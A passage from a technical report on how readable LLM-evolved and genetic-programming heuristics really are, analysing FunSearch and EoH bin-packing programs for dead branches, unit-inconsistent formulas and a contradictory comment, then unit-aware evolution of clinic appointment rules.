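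FunSearch combines evolutionary search with a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. A person writes the program that packs the items and counts the bins. FunSearch changes only the priority function, which starts as Best Fit. It picks two of the functions found so far, puts them in a prompt with the better one last, and asks the model to write the next version. It runs the new function on training problems, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score. When it picks functions for the next prompt, it favours high scores and short code. The results took around a million samples from the model.

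The language model replaces the crossover and mutation steps of genetic programming. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that this helps readability, because a model trained on human code tends to write code with similar traits. But the score depends only on how many bins a function uses.

FunSearch evolved programs for packing two kinds of items. The first kind have whole-number sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 and go into bins that hold 150. The second kind go into bins that hold 100, and their sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which here is a roughly bell-shaped curve with an average near 40. On 1,000 evenly spread items, FunSearch's program used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while Best Fit used 4.94% more. On 100,000 Weibull items, FunSearch's program used 0.03% more and Best Fit used 3.79% more.

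Romera-Paredes and colleagues also wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. That comparison is reasonable for the mathematical problems in the same paper, where the alternative to a few lines of code was a list of more than 200,000 vectors, but less so for bin packing, where the alternative is Best Fit, which takes one line. They did describe a strategy shared by several of the packing programs, which use the tightest bin only if the fit is very tight and otherwise usually pick a bin that keeps more room, which avoids small gaps.

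Before publishing the listings, the researchers removed unused lines, renamed some variables and added comments to make the functions more readable, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023).

### Branches that never matter

FunSearch's best program for the evenly spread items has eleven branches. Each depends only on the gap, the space left in the bin after the item goes in.

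| Gap | Score |
|---|---|
| up to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 (three branches) | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Herrmann and Pallez, who call this program c12, found that much of it has no effect. An empty bin holds 150 and the largest item is 100, so putting an item in an empty bin always leaves a gap of at least 50, which scores 0.99. The program therefore never chooses a bin with a lower score. Gaps of 8 to 21 all score lower, so the program never leaves them, and how it ranks them against each other makes no difference.

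The tests for 9, 12, 15, 18 and 20 and their scores, ten lines of code in all, can be deleted. The test for 21 has to stay, because without it gaps of 8 to 21 would reach the last line and score 0.99, the same as an empty bin.

The decimals affect decisions only through their order. Replacing 0.95 with 0.5 and 0.98 with −3 would change no decision, because both numbers would still be below 0.99. Likewise, the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 could be 400, 30, 2 and 1. The program never acts on a preference for larger gaps, although its scores rise from 0.9 to 0.98 as the gap grows. A reader who overlooks this can waste a lot of effort interpreting the listing, and could even justify the apparent preference, since a larger gap is more likely to be useful later.

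If the item would leave a gap of 7 or less in any bin, the remaining code in c12 uses roughly the tightest such bin. Otherwise it uses the first bin where the item would leave a gap of at least 22. Herrmann and Pallez wrote a simplified version along these lines and compared it with c12 on 1,000 problems with 500 items each. The two versions used the same number of bins in 68.8% of cases and never differed by more than one bin. Both saved about 2% compared with Best Fit.

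In the earlier example, where an item of 60 could go into a bin with 75 or 90 left, c12 scores the gap of 15 at 0.97 and the gap of 30 at 0.99, so it chooses the bin with 90 left and avoids Best Fit's mistake. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain the strategy the same way in their supplement, noting that when no item is smaller than 20, Best Fit may leave gaps of 18 or 19 that no item can fill. However, c12 leaves more bins partly filled and relies on later items to fill them, so Best Fit does better on average when there are fewer than 90 items.

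The thresholds in c12 are sizes, and c12 compares them only with other sizes, so it passes the rescaling test. Its useless branches make it harder to read, but they are not semantically incoherent.

### A score that adds three different dimensions

The best program for the Weibull items, which Herrmann and Pallez call c14, is much shorter. Its first line gives each bin the score

f(b) = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

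where s is the item's size, b is the bin's remaining capacity and c is the capacity of an empty bin. All three are sizes, so the first term is a size squared divided by a size, which is a size. The second term is a pure number, and the third has the dimension of one divided by a size. The sum breaks the rule that only quantities of the same dimension can be added.

The effect appears when the unit changes. Dividing every size by 100 turns an item of 20 and bins of 100 into an item of 0.2 and bins of 1, but the packing problem stays the same. The table gives the three terms, calculated for this reference from the published formula, for a bin that the item would fill exactly.

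| Term | Dimension | Sizes out of 100 | Sizes out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b − c)²/s | size | 320 | 3.2 |
| b²/s² | none | 1 | 1 |
| b²/s³ | 1/size | 0.05 | 5 |
| f(b) | | 321.05 | 9.2 |

In the original unit, the first term dominates. The score falls from 321 at b = 20 to about 25 at b = 95, then rises slightly to 26 for an empty bin. Herrmann and Pallez give the turning point as c/(1 + 1/s + 1/s²), which is about 95 here. In the new unit, the same formula gives 0.03, which is smaller than the item, so the score rises over the whole usable range, from 9.2 to 150.

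The next line of the program reverses the sign of the score for every bin with more free space than the item needs. Only a perfect fit keeps a positive score, so the program chooses it. If no bin fits perfectly, the program chooses the one with the smallest f(b). With sizes out of 100, that is almost always an empty bin, so a program that ended here would open a new bin for nearly every item without a perfect fit. With sizes out of 1, f(b) increases with b for items of every size, so the same two lines amount to Best Fit.

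The program's score has hidden constants, which appear when it is written in full as (b − c)²/s + u·b²/s² + u²·b²/s³, where u is one unit of size. Changing u from 1 to 0.01 would restore the original decisions, but the program's formula leaves u out. The only constants written in it are exponents, and no exponent can act as a fixed conversion factor for items of every size.

If users had to state all sizes in hundredths of a bin, the decisions would be well defined, as fixed units make them for the parcel rule, but someone would still have to explain why a hundredth of a bin matters in packing. A unit checker would flag the sum only if the designers had declared the plain whole numbers in the training data to be sizes.

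### Subtracting the neighbour's score

The last step before c14 returns its scores is

`score[1:] -= score[:-1]`

which takes each bin's score and subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. Priority functions do not normally work this way. Özcan and Parkes describe the usual design for online packing as one that values each option independently and picks the highest. In c14, a bin's chances depend on what happens to stand next to it.

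The table shows three cases for the same item, again calculated for this reference. The item has size 20, or 0.2 in the last row.

| Remaining capacities, in list order | Final scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 60, 100, 100 | −247, 158, 63, 0 | the bin with 60 left |
| 60, 30, 100, 100 | −89, −158, 221, 0 | a new bin |
| 0.3, 0.6, 1, 1 | −16, −39, −95, 0 | a new bin |

In the first row, the bin with 60 left is chosen because its neighbour is nearly full and has a very low score. Swapping the two open bins in the list changes the decision, even though the bins and the item are the same. First Fit also depends on the order of the list, but it uses that order to decide which bin to try first. Nobody has proposed a reason why a nearly full bin should make the next one a better choice.

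Together, the two defects can make c14 use far more bins than it needs. Suppose a long series of identical items of size 20 arrives, and the list always includes spare empty bins. After the first few items, several open bins have 80 left. Each of them scores 0 or less, while the first empty bin after them scores about 10.6. So c14 opens a new bin for every item, although five would fit in each. With sizes out of 1, the same program puts five items in each bin before it starts the next, so the choice of unit alone changes the number of bins by a factor of five. The series looks nothing like the training data, and the example does not show that one unit is generally better.

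A unit constraint during the search would have ruled out the sum of terms with three different dimensions. It would have accepted the subtraction, because two scores from the same formula have the same dimension. Ruling out the subtraction requires an invariance constraint, namely that shuffling the list must not change which kind of bin the item goes into.

### What running c14 revealed

Herrmann and Pallez stopped trying to explain c14 from its code when they reached the neighbour subtraction. They instead ran it on 50,000 Weibull items and compared each decision with what Worst Fit would have done. When neither rule opened a new bin, the two usually chose the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when an open one still had room. In those cases, the gap that Worst Fit would have left was mostly below about 20.

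In their approximate description, c14 uses a bin that the item fits perfectly if there is one. Otherwise it uses the emptiest open bin if that leaves a gap of more than about 20, and opens a new bin if it doesn't. They note that c14 departs from this tendency by a non-negligible amount. The second row of the table above is one such departure, because the bin with 60 left would have kept a gap of 40.

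The number 20 does not appear in the program, whose only numbers are 1, 2, 3 and −1. The two experts needed several rounds of experiments to find it, and they report only the successful ones. They conclude that a complete black box would have required the same kind of work.

This is a strong result about c14, but their general test for interpretability is open to question. The definition they adopt requires that a user be able to predict a method's results correctly and efficiently, and they ask whether someone reading the code could have predicted that it would beat Best Fit. Hardly any packing rule would pass, because whether it beats Best Fit depends on the items as well as the code. Even c12, which they explain well, loses to Best Fit when there are few items. Anyone with a calculator can predict what c14 will do with a given item, but it is hard to say anything general about its decisions.

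### A comment that contradicts the code

In *Evolution of Heuristics*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) tried to give the search more guidance. Their system, EoH, prompts a language model to describe each new rule in words before writing the code, and evolves the description and code together. It needed only about 2,000 queries to the model. The best program for the Weibull items has explanatory comments and variable names such as `ulti`, for utilization.

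With the gap written as r = b − s, the program's score is

b / ((eʳ + 0.7) × eʳ) + (s/b) × √r + bonus

The bonus is 0.8 if the gap is more than three times the item's size, and 0.3 otherwise. The code stores it in a variable called `adjust`, followed by the comment "hybrid adjustment term to penalize large bins". But the code chooses the bin with the highest score, so the larger bonus favours bins with a lot of room.

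The table gives the scores for an item of 20 when empty bins hold 100, as calculated for this reference.

| Remaining capacity | Exponential term | Square-root term | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.76 | 0 | 0.3 | 12.06 |
| 21 | 2.26 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 3.51 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 2.24 | 0.3 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 0.8 | 2.59 |

If the only choices are a bin with 40 left and an empty bin, the program chooses the empty one by a margin of 0.05. A reader who trusted the comment would expect the empty bin to get the smaller bonus, and so would wrongly predict that the bin with 40 left wins by 3.04 to 2.09.

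The comment probably describes the bonus, because the word "adjustment" matches the variable `adjust`, the exponential term has a comment of its own, and Herrmann and Pallez also print the comment with the bonus. In the original layout, however, the comment stands on its own line between the bonus and the exponential term. It would be correct if it described the exponential term, which does shrink as the gap grows. The error affects a minority of decisions, because the larger bonus requires an item smaller than a quarter of a bin, and about 15% of the Weibull items are that small.

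Other labels are also imprecise. The generated description mentions a "weighted average", but the code adds its terms without weights. A comment calls the gap r the "remaining capacity", but the remaining capacity is the input b. The utilization term, 1 − r/b, simplifies to s/b, the share of the free space that the item would take up. A reader might well expect it to measure how full the bin is.

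The formula also mixes dimensions, since it takes the exponential of a size and adds a pure number to the square root of a size. With whole-number sizes, the exponential usefully detects gaps of 0 or 1. If every size is divided by 100, gaps are always less than 1 and the exponential hardly changes. An item of size 0.2 then scores 0.42 for a perfect fit and 1.13 for an empty bin, so the program does not choose the perfect fit.

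Newer systems still produce such code. *HiFo-Prompt* (2025) includes a packing function that adds 1 to the cube of a size and multiplies the result by random noise with a standard deviation of 20%. According to its comment, the noise helps break ties, but noise that strong can also reverse the order of scores that were not tied.

A program in *RefineEvo* (2026) has a step labelled "Dynamic weight balancing". It multiplies three weights by 1 minus a fifth of the variance of the remaining capacities, then keeps each weight between 0.05 and 0.65. Variance is measured in squared units of size, so the step's effect depends on the unit. This reference calculates that all three weights equal 0.05 whenever the variance exceeds 5, as it nearly always does with whole-number sizes in bins of 100. If sizes are fractions of a bin, the variance cannot exceed 0.25, and all three weights shrink together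 by at most 5%. The step does not do what its label suggests in either unit, because the weights either become equal or keep the same proportions.

### Two thresholds instead

Herrmann and Pallez concluded that c12, c14 and the EoH program exploit the same principle, which they wrote as a rule with two thresholds. An item goes into the bin it fits most tightly if the gap left there would be no larger than the lower threshold. Otherwise it goes into a bin that would keep a gap of at least the upper threshold, chosen by First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit. If no such bin exists, the item goes into a new one.

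They tried many pairs of thresholds on each kind of item and compared the best pair with the generated programs on 1,000 problems:

| Items | Thresholds | Choice among roomy bins | Fewer bins than Best Fit | Fewer bins than generated programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even spread, 20 to 100 | 5 and 24 | First Fit | 2.71% | 0.71% (c12) |
| Weibull | 1 and 21 | Worst Fit | 3.39% | 0.12% (c14), 0.15% (EoH) |

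The margins over c14 and EoH are tiny, so the main gain is simplicity. Finding the thresholds took a few minutes on a laptop, and several other pairs of thresholds did about as well.

The upper threshold makes sense because a gap smaller than the smallest item can never be filled, and a gap only slightly larger is nearly as bad. If sizes are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 20 to 100, only 2 of the 81 sizes fit into a gap of 21. Herrmann and Pallez, in the talk *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (2025), based a rule on this for evenly spread sizes that start at x. The rule sets the lower threshold to x/3 and the upper one to x + 1, or about 7 and 21 for the items that c12 was evolved on.

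Someone who understands the upper threshold can recalculate it when the items change. If the smallest item is 35, the recipe gives 36, while c12 would still accept gaps of 22 to 34 that no item can fill. The −17.5 in the fertiliser program is an accidental constant, so no one can work out from a new schedule what should replace it.

The lower threshold is less well founded. Dividing the smallest size by three fits the experiments, but Herrmann and Pallez give no argument for it, and their own search favored 5 to 7. Weibull items have no clear minimum size, so the talk sets the threshold at the size below which 8.4% of the items fall. That percentage is the share of items below 20 in the original data, and the 20 itself came from experiments. The percentage may carry over to other Weibull distributions, but it was measured, not derived from the packing problem.

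The same rule also explains a FunSearch program that looks quite different. Its main line computes 1.56b − s − 4 log b + 0.16. The next line replaces every result above s with 0.56s, and the program then reverses the sign. By a calculation made for this reference, an item of 50 goes into the tightest bin if the gap is at most 10, never leaves a gap of 11 to 25, and treats all larger gaps as equally good. For an item of 80, the forbidden gaps run from 12 to 34. The logarithm of a size is semantically incoherent, and nothing about the smallest item explains why the forbidden range should grow with the size of the current item. Yet a reader who already knows to look for two thresholds can find them with a few lines of algebra.

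### Other items and other scales

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five generated programs and five hand-written rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best Fit came first, using 5.85% more bins than a lower bound on average. c12 came second and EoH eighth. c14 came last, using 113.21% more bins than the bound on average.

Scale could explain part of this, because the capacities in these datasets range from 50 to 1.5 million, and the relative weights of c14's three terms change as the numbers grow. Liu and colleagues had already seen a milder decline when they raised the capacity. On 1,000 Weibull items, c14's excess rose from 3.78% with bins of 100 to 6.75% with bins of 500. Best Fit's excess changed little, from 4.87% to 4.50%, as one would expect if the items grew in proportion to the bins. But scale cannot explain all of it, because c14 was the worst program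 on every dataset, including one with Weibull items and bins of 100 where only the parameters of the distribution differed from its training data.

The good result for c12 may also be weaker evidence for its special rule than it seems. The rule's thresholds of 7 and 21 are fixed, and in a bin of capacity 100,000 a gap of 8 to 21 is rare. On such problems c12 behaves almost exactly like First Fit, so it probably did well there because the rule hardly ever applied.

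Sim and colleagues also retuned the constants in the generated programs, using new problems of the kind each program had evolved on. Over the whole set of benchmarks, this changed the excess by at most 2.5%. Retuning raised c12's excess even on familiar items, from 2.47% to 5.16% on problems with 1,000 items, which is slightly worse than Best Fit. The tuning software could adjust ten thresholds but wasn't given the information that only a few of them matter. Herrmann and Pallez had reduced the problem to two thresholds before searching, and they found an improvement.

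Their rule beat all the generated programs and standard rules on every distribution they tried. The comparison favours their rule, because they chose new thresholds for each distribution while c12 and c14 kept the old constants. They acknowledge that their rule would be just as specialised with fixed thresholds. It also has the same weakness when there are few items. If all the items are smaller than the upper threshold, the rule leaves the last part of each bin empty. With a threshold of 21 and bins of 100, it could then need up to 27% more bins than necessary.

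### Whether reading the code helped

Supporters of FunSearch can fairly reply that two experts examined generated code, noticed what it did and came up with a simpler rule that works better. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had proposed almost exactly this process, in which the system suggests a solution and researchers look for features of interest. Herrmann and Pallez concede that their study seems to support that process, and that it probably helped to know in advance that something better than Best Fit existed.

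The text of c12 helped the experts a great deal, because both thresholds are in the listing and simple reasoning removes the rest of the code. For c14, the experts learned from the program's decisions, which they could have recorded just as well from a neural network. They were milder about this in the talk than in the later paper, and described the programs as interpretable but perhaps "not that easily".

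The strongest case for reading generated code comes from a different problem in the FunSearch paper, that of admissible sets. These are collections of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 that mathematicians use to construct larger objects. One evolved program went through twelve coordinates and used only the remainder of each coordinate's number after division by 4. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that this treats coordinates 0, 4 and 8 alike, and does the same within each of the other three groups. They checked that the set had this symmetry, then searched only among symmetric sets. This raised the best known lower bound for the underlying problem from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

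Here the readable step corresponded to a property of the problem, because cycling the coordinates within a group leaves an admissible set admissible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had also made the program easier to understand before they drew their conclusions. They describe in the supplement how they evolved it further with a small penalty for each vector that it ranked highly but that could not go into the set. The new version had nine conditions instead of four, but the pattern was easier to see.

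## Clinic appointment rules forced to respect units

The fertiliser and bin-packing programs all came from searches without a unit check, so we cannot tell from them how much such a check would have reduced performance or how much sense the resulting rules would have made. The strongest recent test is by Zhang and colleagues, who evolved rules that decide when each patient should arrive at a clinic and compared seven versions of genetic programming that handle units in different ways. Their own version produced rules with no unit errors and almost no loss in performance, but one of its best rules still subtracts a cost ratio from a patient's place in the queue.

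### Discouraging unit errors or forbidding them

The idea of using units in genetic programming goes back to *Dimensionally Aware Genetic Programming* (Keijzer and Babovic, 1999). Keijzer and Babovic used units because the information in them could make the search more efficient, and because formulas with consistent units should be easier to interpret. *Scientific Discovery using Genetic Programming* describes using units "to guide or restrict the search", and later methods do one or the other.

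Methods that guide the search allow unit errors but discourage them. In one method, culling, each crossover or mutation produces several offspring and the system keeps only the one with the smallest unit errors. Another method adds a penalty for unit errors to the score. A system can also treat performance and unit consistency as separate objectives and keep every program that no other program beats on both.

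Methods that restrict the search, usually with a grammar, make unit errors impossible. Ratle and Sebag describe such a grammar for physical formulas in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*. It has a separate symbol for each permitted unit. The symbol for a length can expand into a length plus a length, or a speed times a time, but not into a length plus a time. Crossover can exchange only branches that grew from the same symbol. With three basic dimensions and integer exponents from −2 to 2, the grammar needs 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 symbols, and grammars of this kind can contain thousands of expansion rules.

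Ratle and Sebag worked on physical laws. Durasevic, Jakobovic and colleagues (2020) also found that units can guide a search for such laws efficiently, in *Fitness Landscape Analysis of Dimensionally-Aware Genetic Programming Featuring Feynman Equations*. Results for scheduling were less encouraging. Đurašević, Jakobović and Knežević tried the unit-aware method on rules that assign jobs to machines in *Adaptive scheduling on unrelated machines with genetic programming*. Planinić, Ðurasević and Jakobović later wrote in *Towards Interpretable Dispatching Rules* that an earlier attempt, apparently this one, had produced rules that were dimensionally correct but no more interpretable.

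### The dimension gap

Zhang and colleagues used the dimension gap, a measure of how inconsistent a rule is, to compare methods that allow unit errors. They adapted it from earlier research on workshop schedules.

Time is the only dimension in the clinic problem, so a single exponent describes the units of each quantity. The average length of a consultation, M, and its standard deviation, V, are times and have exponent 1. A patient's place in the queue, i, is a pure number and has exponent 0. The first patient has i = 0.

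Addition, subtraction, maximum and minimum each increase the gap by the difference between their two inputs' exponents. An if-then-else increases it by the difference between the exponents of its two alternatives. Multiplication, division and square roots add nothing, because they accept any units. When two exponents differ, the calculation assigns their average to the result and continues up the tree. At the top, it adds the difference between the tree's exponent and the required one.

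The small tree (M + i) × V has to produce a time. This example and the repair below were made for this reference.

| Step | Exponent of time | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| M + i | average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5 | 1 |
| (M + i) × V | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0 |
| comparison with the required exponent of 1 | | 0.5 |

The total gap is 1.5. An exponent of 0.5 has no physical meaning here, and the averaging only lets the count continue past the first error.

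This makes the measure rather rough. The bin-packing program c14 adds a size, a pure number and the inverse of a size, with exponents 1, 0 and −1. Adding them in that order gives a gap of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Adding the size and the inverse first gives a gap of 2, because their average exponent is 0, which matches the pure number's. The two sums have the same value and contain the same unit error. Only a gap of 0 has a clear meaning, which is that the formula contains no unit errors.

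### How the repair works

Zhang and colleagues wanted to guarantee a gap of 0 without the restrictions of a grammar. Their system lets crossover and mutation combine parts freely, then repairs each rule before scoring it.

The repair can replace one input with another, or one operation with another that takes the same number of inputs, but it keeps the shape of the tree. Each change carries a penalty of 1 divided by the depth of the changed part, where the top of the tree has depth 1. The system searches for the set of changes that removes every unit error with the lowest total penalty, which favors making few changes and making them far from the top.

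This is an integer programming problem, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here they are yes-or-no variables that record whether each part changes and what kind of part replaces it. Linear constraints make every exponent follow from the ones below it in the tree. The right constraint depends on which operation the solver chooses, so each constraint includes a large number that switches it off when the solver chooses a different one. If no set of changes can repair the tree, the system replaces a branch at random and tries again.

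In (M + i) × V, the inputs M and i are at depth 3, so changing either carries a penalty of 1/3. Replacing i with a time would make the sum consistent, but multiplying that sum by V would give a time squared. Replacing M with a pure number works, because a pure number times V is a time. Any other repair carries a penalty of at least 1/2, so the solver selects the replacement of M.

The solver determines only that the new input must be a pure number. The system then chooses among seven options: the number of patients, the patient's place, the probability that a patient fails to show up, the probability of a walk-in, the cost ratio, a random whole number from 0 to 2, or a random fraction. It chooses at random in the first round and later favours inputs that are common in the best rules so far. One possible result is (CR + i) × V, where CR is the cost ratio and i is the patient's place. This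 repaired tree has a gap of 0, although it adds a cost ratio to a place in a queue.

### Twenty-four simulated clinics

Each simulated clinic has one doctor and a 210-minute session. Either 10 patients have appointments, with an average consultation of 21 minutes, or 20 patients do, with an average of 10.5 minutes. The standard deviation of consultation time is 40%, 60% or 80% of the average. The probability of a no-show (PN) and the probability of a walk-in (PW) are each either 0 or 15%, which gives 24 combinations in all.

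A rule gives the appointment time of patient i as a pure number times M, plus a correction that must be a time. Zhang and colleagues chose this form because hand-designed rules usually have it. Three further instructions keep the timetable feasible. They change a negative time to 0, and they replace a time that is earlier than the previous patient's, or after the end of the session, with the previous patient's time.

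The search minimises a cost per patient:

cost = waiting time + CR × (10 × doctor's idle time + 15 × overtime)

All 24 clinics have a CR of 0.1, so a minute of idle time counts as much as a minute of one patient's waiting, and a minute of overtime counts one and a half times as much.

Every search began with 256 rules, ran for up to 50 rounds, and scored each rule on 15,000 simulated sessions. Zhang and colleagues ran each method 30 times on each clinic. The table gives averages over all clinics and includes OFFSET, the best of six rules designed by hand. Program size is the number of inputs, constants and operations.

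| Method | Average cost | Dimension gap | Program size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unit check | 20.27 | 3.20 | 32 |
| Culling | 20.30 | 3.14 | 34 |
| Penalty | 20.37 | 2.50 | 29 |
| Two objectives | 20.56 | 0.31 | 14 |
| Strict types | 20.67 | 0 | 49 |
| Grammar | 21.06 | 0 | 105 |
| Repair | 20.29 | 0 | 34 |
| OFFSET (by hand) | 20.82 | 0 | – |

With repair, programs performed worse than those from the unrestricted search by an average of 0.013 minutes per patient, or less than a second. Unrestricted search did significantly better in a few clinics, but most showed no significant difference. Repair made the programs about 6% longer and increased the average running time from 51 to 61 seconds.

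The rules from the repair method had an average cost 2.6% lower than OFFSET's. Zhang and colleagues write that these rules beat every hand-made rule in every clinic, but according to their own averages OFFSET had a slightly lower cost in four of the 24 clinics, all with 20 patients and highly variable consultations. OFFSET also uses the same two coefficients in every clinic, whereas the search produced new rules for each one.

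### Why consistency cost so little

Strict types, the grammar and repair all guarantee a gap of 0, but they raise the cost by 2.0%, 3.9% and 0.1% respectively, compared with using no unit check. The extra cost therefore seems to come mainly from how a method enforces consistency. Someone who had tried only strict types and the grammar could reasonably have concluded that consistent units themselves add that much cost. Zhang and colleagues argue that both methods limit which branches crossover can exchange, so the search gets stuck more easily. The grammar did worse on average than OFFSET, which people wrote without any search.

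The experiment's design also helps to explain why requiring consistent units did so little harm to the results. Each search dealt with a single clinic, where M, V and the number of patients are fixed and only i changes from one patient to the next. A rule therefore amounts to a list of 10 or 20 appointment times, and any such list can be written as pure numbers multiplied by M. This means a unit constraint cannot rule out any timetable, though it can make a good one easier or harder to find. The result is good evidence that repair avoids the search problems of the strict methods, but weaker evidence that consistent units would do as little harm in a problem where several measured quantities vary from case to case.

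The two-objective method deserves attention despite its higher cost. Its programs were less than half as long as those from repair, and their average gap of 0.31 suggests that most contained no unit error. Their cost was 1.4% higher, a difference of about 17 seconds per patient, which a clinic that wanted to work through its rule by hand might well accept.

### A place in the queue minus a cost ratio

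Zhang and colleagues printed three of their best rules after simplifying the formulas. The first comes from a clinic with 10 patients, an average consultation of 21 minutes, a standard deviation of 80% and neither no-shows nor walk-ins:

time = (i − CR) × M + (min(0.2 × CR × i², 0.8) − 0.2) × M

The second comes from a clinic that differs only in having 15% walk-ins. CV stands for V / M, which is 0.8 in both clinics:

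time = (i − 0.31003) × M + 0.18 × min(PW × (i − PW − 1) / CV, 1) × i × V

Every addition, subtraction and minimum in these formulas combines quantities with the same exponent, and the result is always a time. The rules also pass the rescaling test, because a clinic that measures M and V in hours gets the same appointments in hours without adjusting the constants. Zhang and colleagues allowed only pure numbers as constants, so a rule can express a duration only as a multiple of M or V.

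Respecting units makes the second rule easier to interpret. Its 0.31003 means 31% of an average consultation, or about six and a half minutes. The number may have come from a random draw, but its effect makes sense, because booking patients slightly early gives the doctor someone to see when a consultation ends sooner than expected.

But the first rule also contains `i − CR`, where `i` is a patient's place in the queue and `CR` expresses how much the clinic values the doctor's time compared with the patients'. Subtracting one from the other makes no sense, but the unit check accepts it because both are pure numbers.

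The second rule's `i − PW − 1` subtracts the probability of a walk-in from a place in the queue. The subtraction makes little sense even if PW is read as the expected number of walk-ins per scheduled patient, which would make both terms counts. The expected number of walk-ins grows as the session goes on, but the rule subtracts the same 0.15 for every patient. The sign is also odd, because walk-ins keep the doctor busy, which is a reason to book the other patients later, and the subtraction books them earlier.

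Hand-made rules also subtract from i. OFFSET contains i − k, where k depends on the number of patients and marks the point at which the intervals change. The difference is how many places a patient is from that point. A check based only on dimensions treats i − k and i − CR as equally good.

### The first appointment and the dome

The table shows the first rule worked out for all ten patients, with M = 21 and CR = 0.1. The values were calculated for this report from the published formula.

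| i | Appointment (minutes from the start) | Minutes after the previous patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.3, reset to 0 | – |
| 1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 37.4 | 22.3 |
| 3 | 60.5 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 84.4 | 23.9 |
| 5 | 109.2 | 24.8 |
| 6 | 134.8 | 25.6 |
| 7 | 157.5 | 22.7 |
| 8 | 178.5 | 21.0 |
| 9 | 199.5 | 21.0 |

For the first patient, the formula reduces to −0.1 × 21 − 0.2 × 21 = −6.3. This result puts the appointment 6.3 minutes before the session begins, so the separate instruction about negative times moves it to 0.

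The intervals grow and then shrink, a pattern known as a dome. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research found the same pattern in optimal schedules. They explain that short intervals at the start keep the doctor from sitting idle, longer ones in the middle reduce waiting, and shorter ones towards the end limit overtime. They attribute the shape to three features that their printed rules share: i raised to a power greater than 1, a subtracted constant and a minimum that caps the growth.

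The table supports most of this. The i² term makes each interval from the second to the sixth 0.84 minutes longer than the one before. The cap takes effect at i = 7, after which the intervals return to 21 minutes. But the early intervals don't match their account, which is that the correction is negative for i below 4 and so the intervals are shorter than M. A negative correction makes an appointment earlier, but the length of an interval depends on how the correction changes from one patient to the next. The second and third intervals are already longer than 21 minutes. Only the first is shorter, because of the reset. Without the reset, it would be 21.4 minutes.

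The strange subtraction contributes very little to the dome. Removing `− CR` from the first bracket would delay every appointment after the first by 2.1 minutes and change only the first interval. The CR inside the minimum matters much more, because 0.2 × CR equals 0.02, the factor that sets how fast the intervals grow. In the second rule, too, the PW in front of the bracket matters much more than the one inside it, since deleting PW from `i − PW − 1` would move no appointment by more than about half a minute.

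The third printed rule contains neither CR nor PW, and it depends on a reset at the other end of the session. It comes from a clinic with 20 patients, an average consultation of 10.5 minutes, a standard deviation of 40% and 15% walk-ins:

time = i × M + 0.43479 × min((0.43479 × i − 2) × √i, i) × V

According to a calculation made for this report, the formula gives 209.5 minutes for the eighteenth patient, 221.9 for the nineteenth and 234.2 for the last. The session ends at 210 minutes, so the instruction about late times moves the last two patients to the eighteenth patient's time, and all three have appointments half a minute before the session ends. Although the formula has consistent units, a receptionist who knew only the formula would produce a different timetable from the one the simulation scored.

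### Names for numbers that never changed

CR was 0.1 in every clinic, and PW was constant within each. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for each clinic, so each rule was trained on only one value of CR and one of PW. In the search, CR was therefore just another way to write 0.1. When they explain the dome, they substitute CR = 0.1 and treat the result as a constant.

With numbers in place of the names, the first rule becomes

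time = (i − 0.3 + min(0.02 × i², 0.8)) × M

This version gives the same ten appointments and is easier to understand. Patients arrive early by 30% of a consultation's length, with an allowance that grows during the session up to a limit. The 0.3 is very close to the 0.31003 that the search wrote as a plain number in the second rule. This similarity suggests that booking patients about six minutes early helps in both clinics, and that the search wrote a third of this offset as CR because CR happened to have a convenient value.

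The names can mislead someone who uses them to predict what the rule will do. Suppose the first clinic decides that the doctor's time matters only half as much as before, and changes CR to 0.05. Patients' waiting now matters more by comparison, so patients should generally come later. By this reference's calculation, the rule would instead call six of the ten patients earlier, including the seventh, by 6.5 minutes. A reader who looked only at `i − CR` would have expected later appointments, because a smaller CR makes that part of the formula larger. For those six patients, the change in the CR next to i² outweighs this effect.

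PW in the second rule fails a similar test, which can be checked against the published results. The two clinics differ only in walk-ins, so setting PW to 0 turns the second clinic into the first. The second rule then loses its whole correction and spaces all patients after the second exactly 21 minutes apart, which means its dome depends entirely on walk-ins. But the rule that the search found for the first clinic has a clear dome, so a good timetable can have one without walk-ins.

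M and V never changed during a search either, but the unit constraint helps a rule generalize to some other values of them. If every duration in a clinic doubles, including the session, the problem is the same in a different unit, so the times in the best timetable double. A rule with consistent units also doubles its appointment times, even if the search used only one value of M. No similar argument applies to CR or PW, because changing a pure number changes the problem itself. The argument also doesn't cover a clinic where consultations become longer but the session does not.

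A more detailed type system could treat places, probabilities and cost ratios as different kinds of number. It would reject `i − CR` and `i − PW` and could still accept OFFSET's `i − k`. This would probably change little in the timetables, because the search could use 0.1 or 0.15 instead, but an arbitrary number would no longer look like a response to the clinic's priorities. The system would not catch every misleading name. It would have to allow `0.2 × CR × i²`, the term that moves appointments in the wrong direction, because multiplying by a ratio is normally legitimate.

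Training on varied clinics would address the problem more directly, because a rule that misused an input would score worse when that input changed. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier researchers who designed "universal" appointment rules for clinics with different rates of no-shows and walk-ins. Zhang's team could have done part of this by scoring each rule on all 24 of their own clinics. That would have tested how the rule used PW, but not how it used CR, which was the same in every clinic.

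## Physical equations found under unit and invariance constraints

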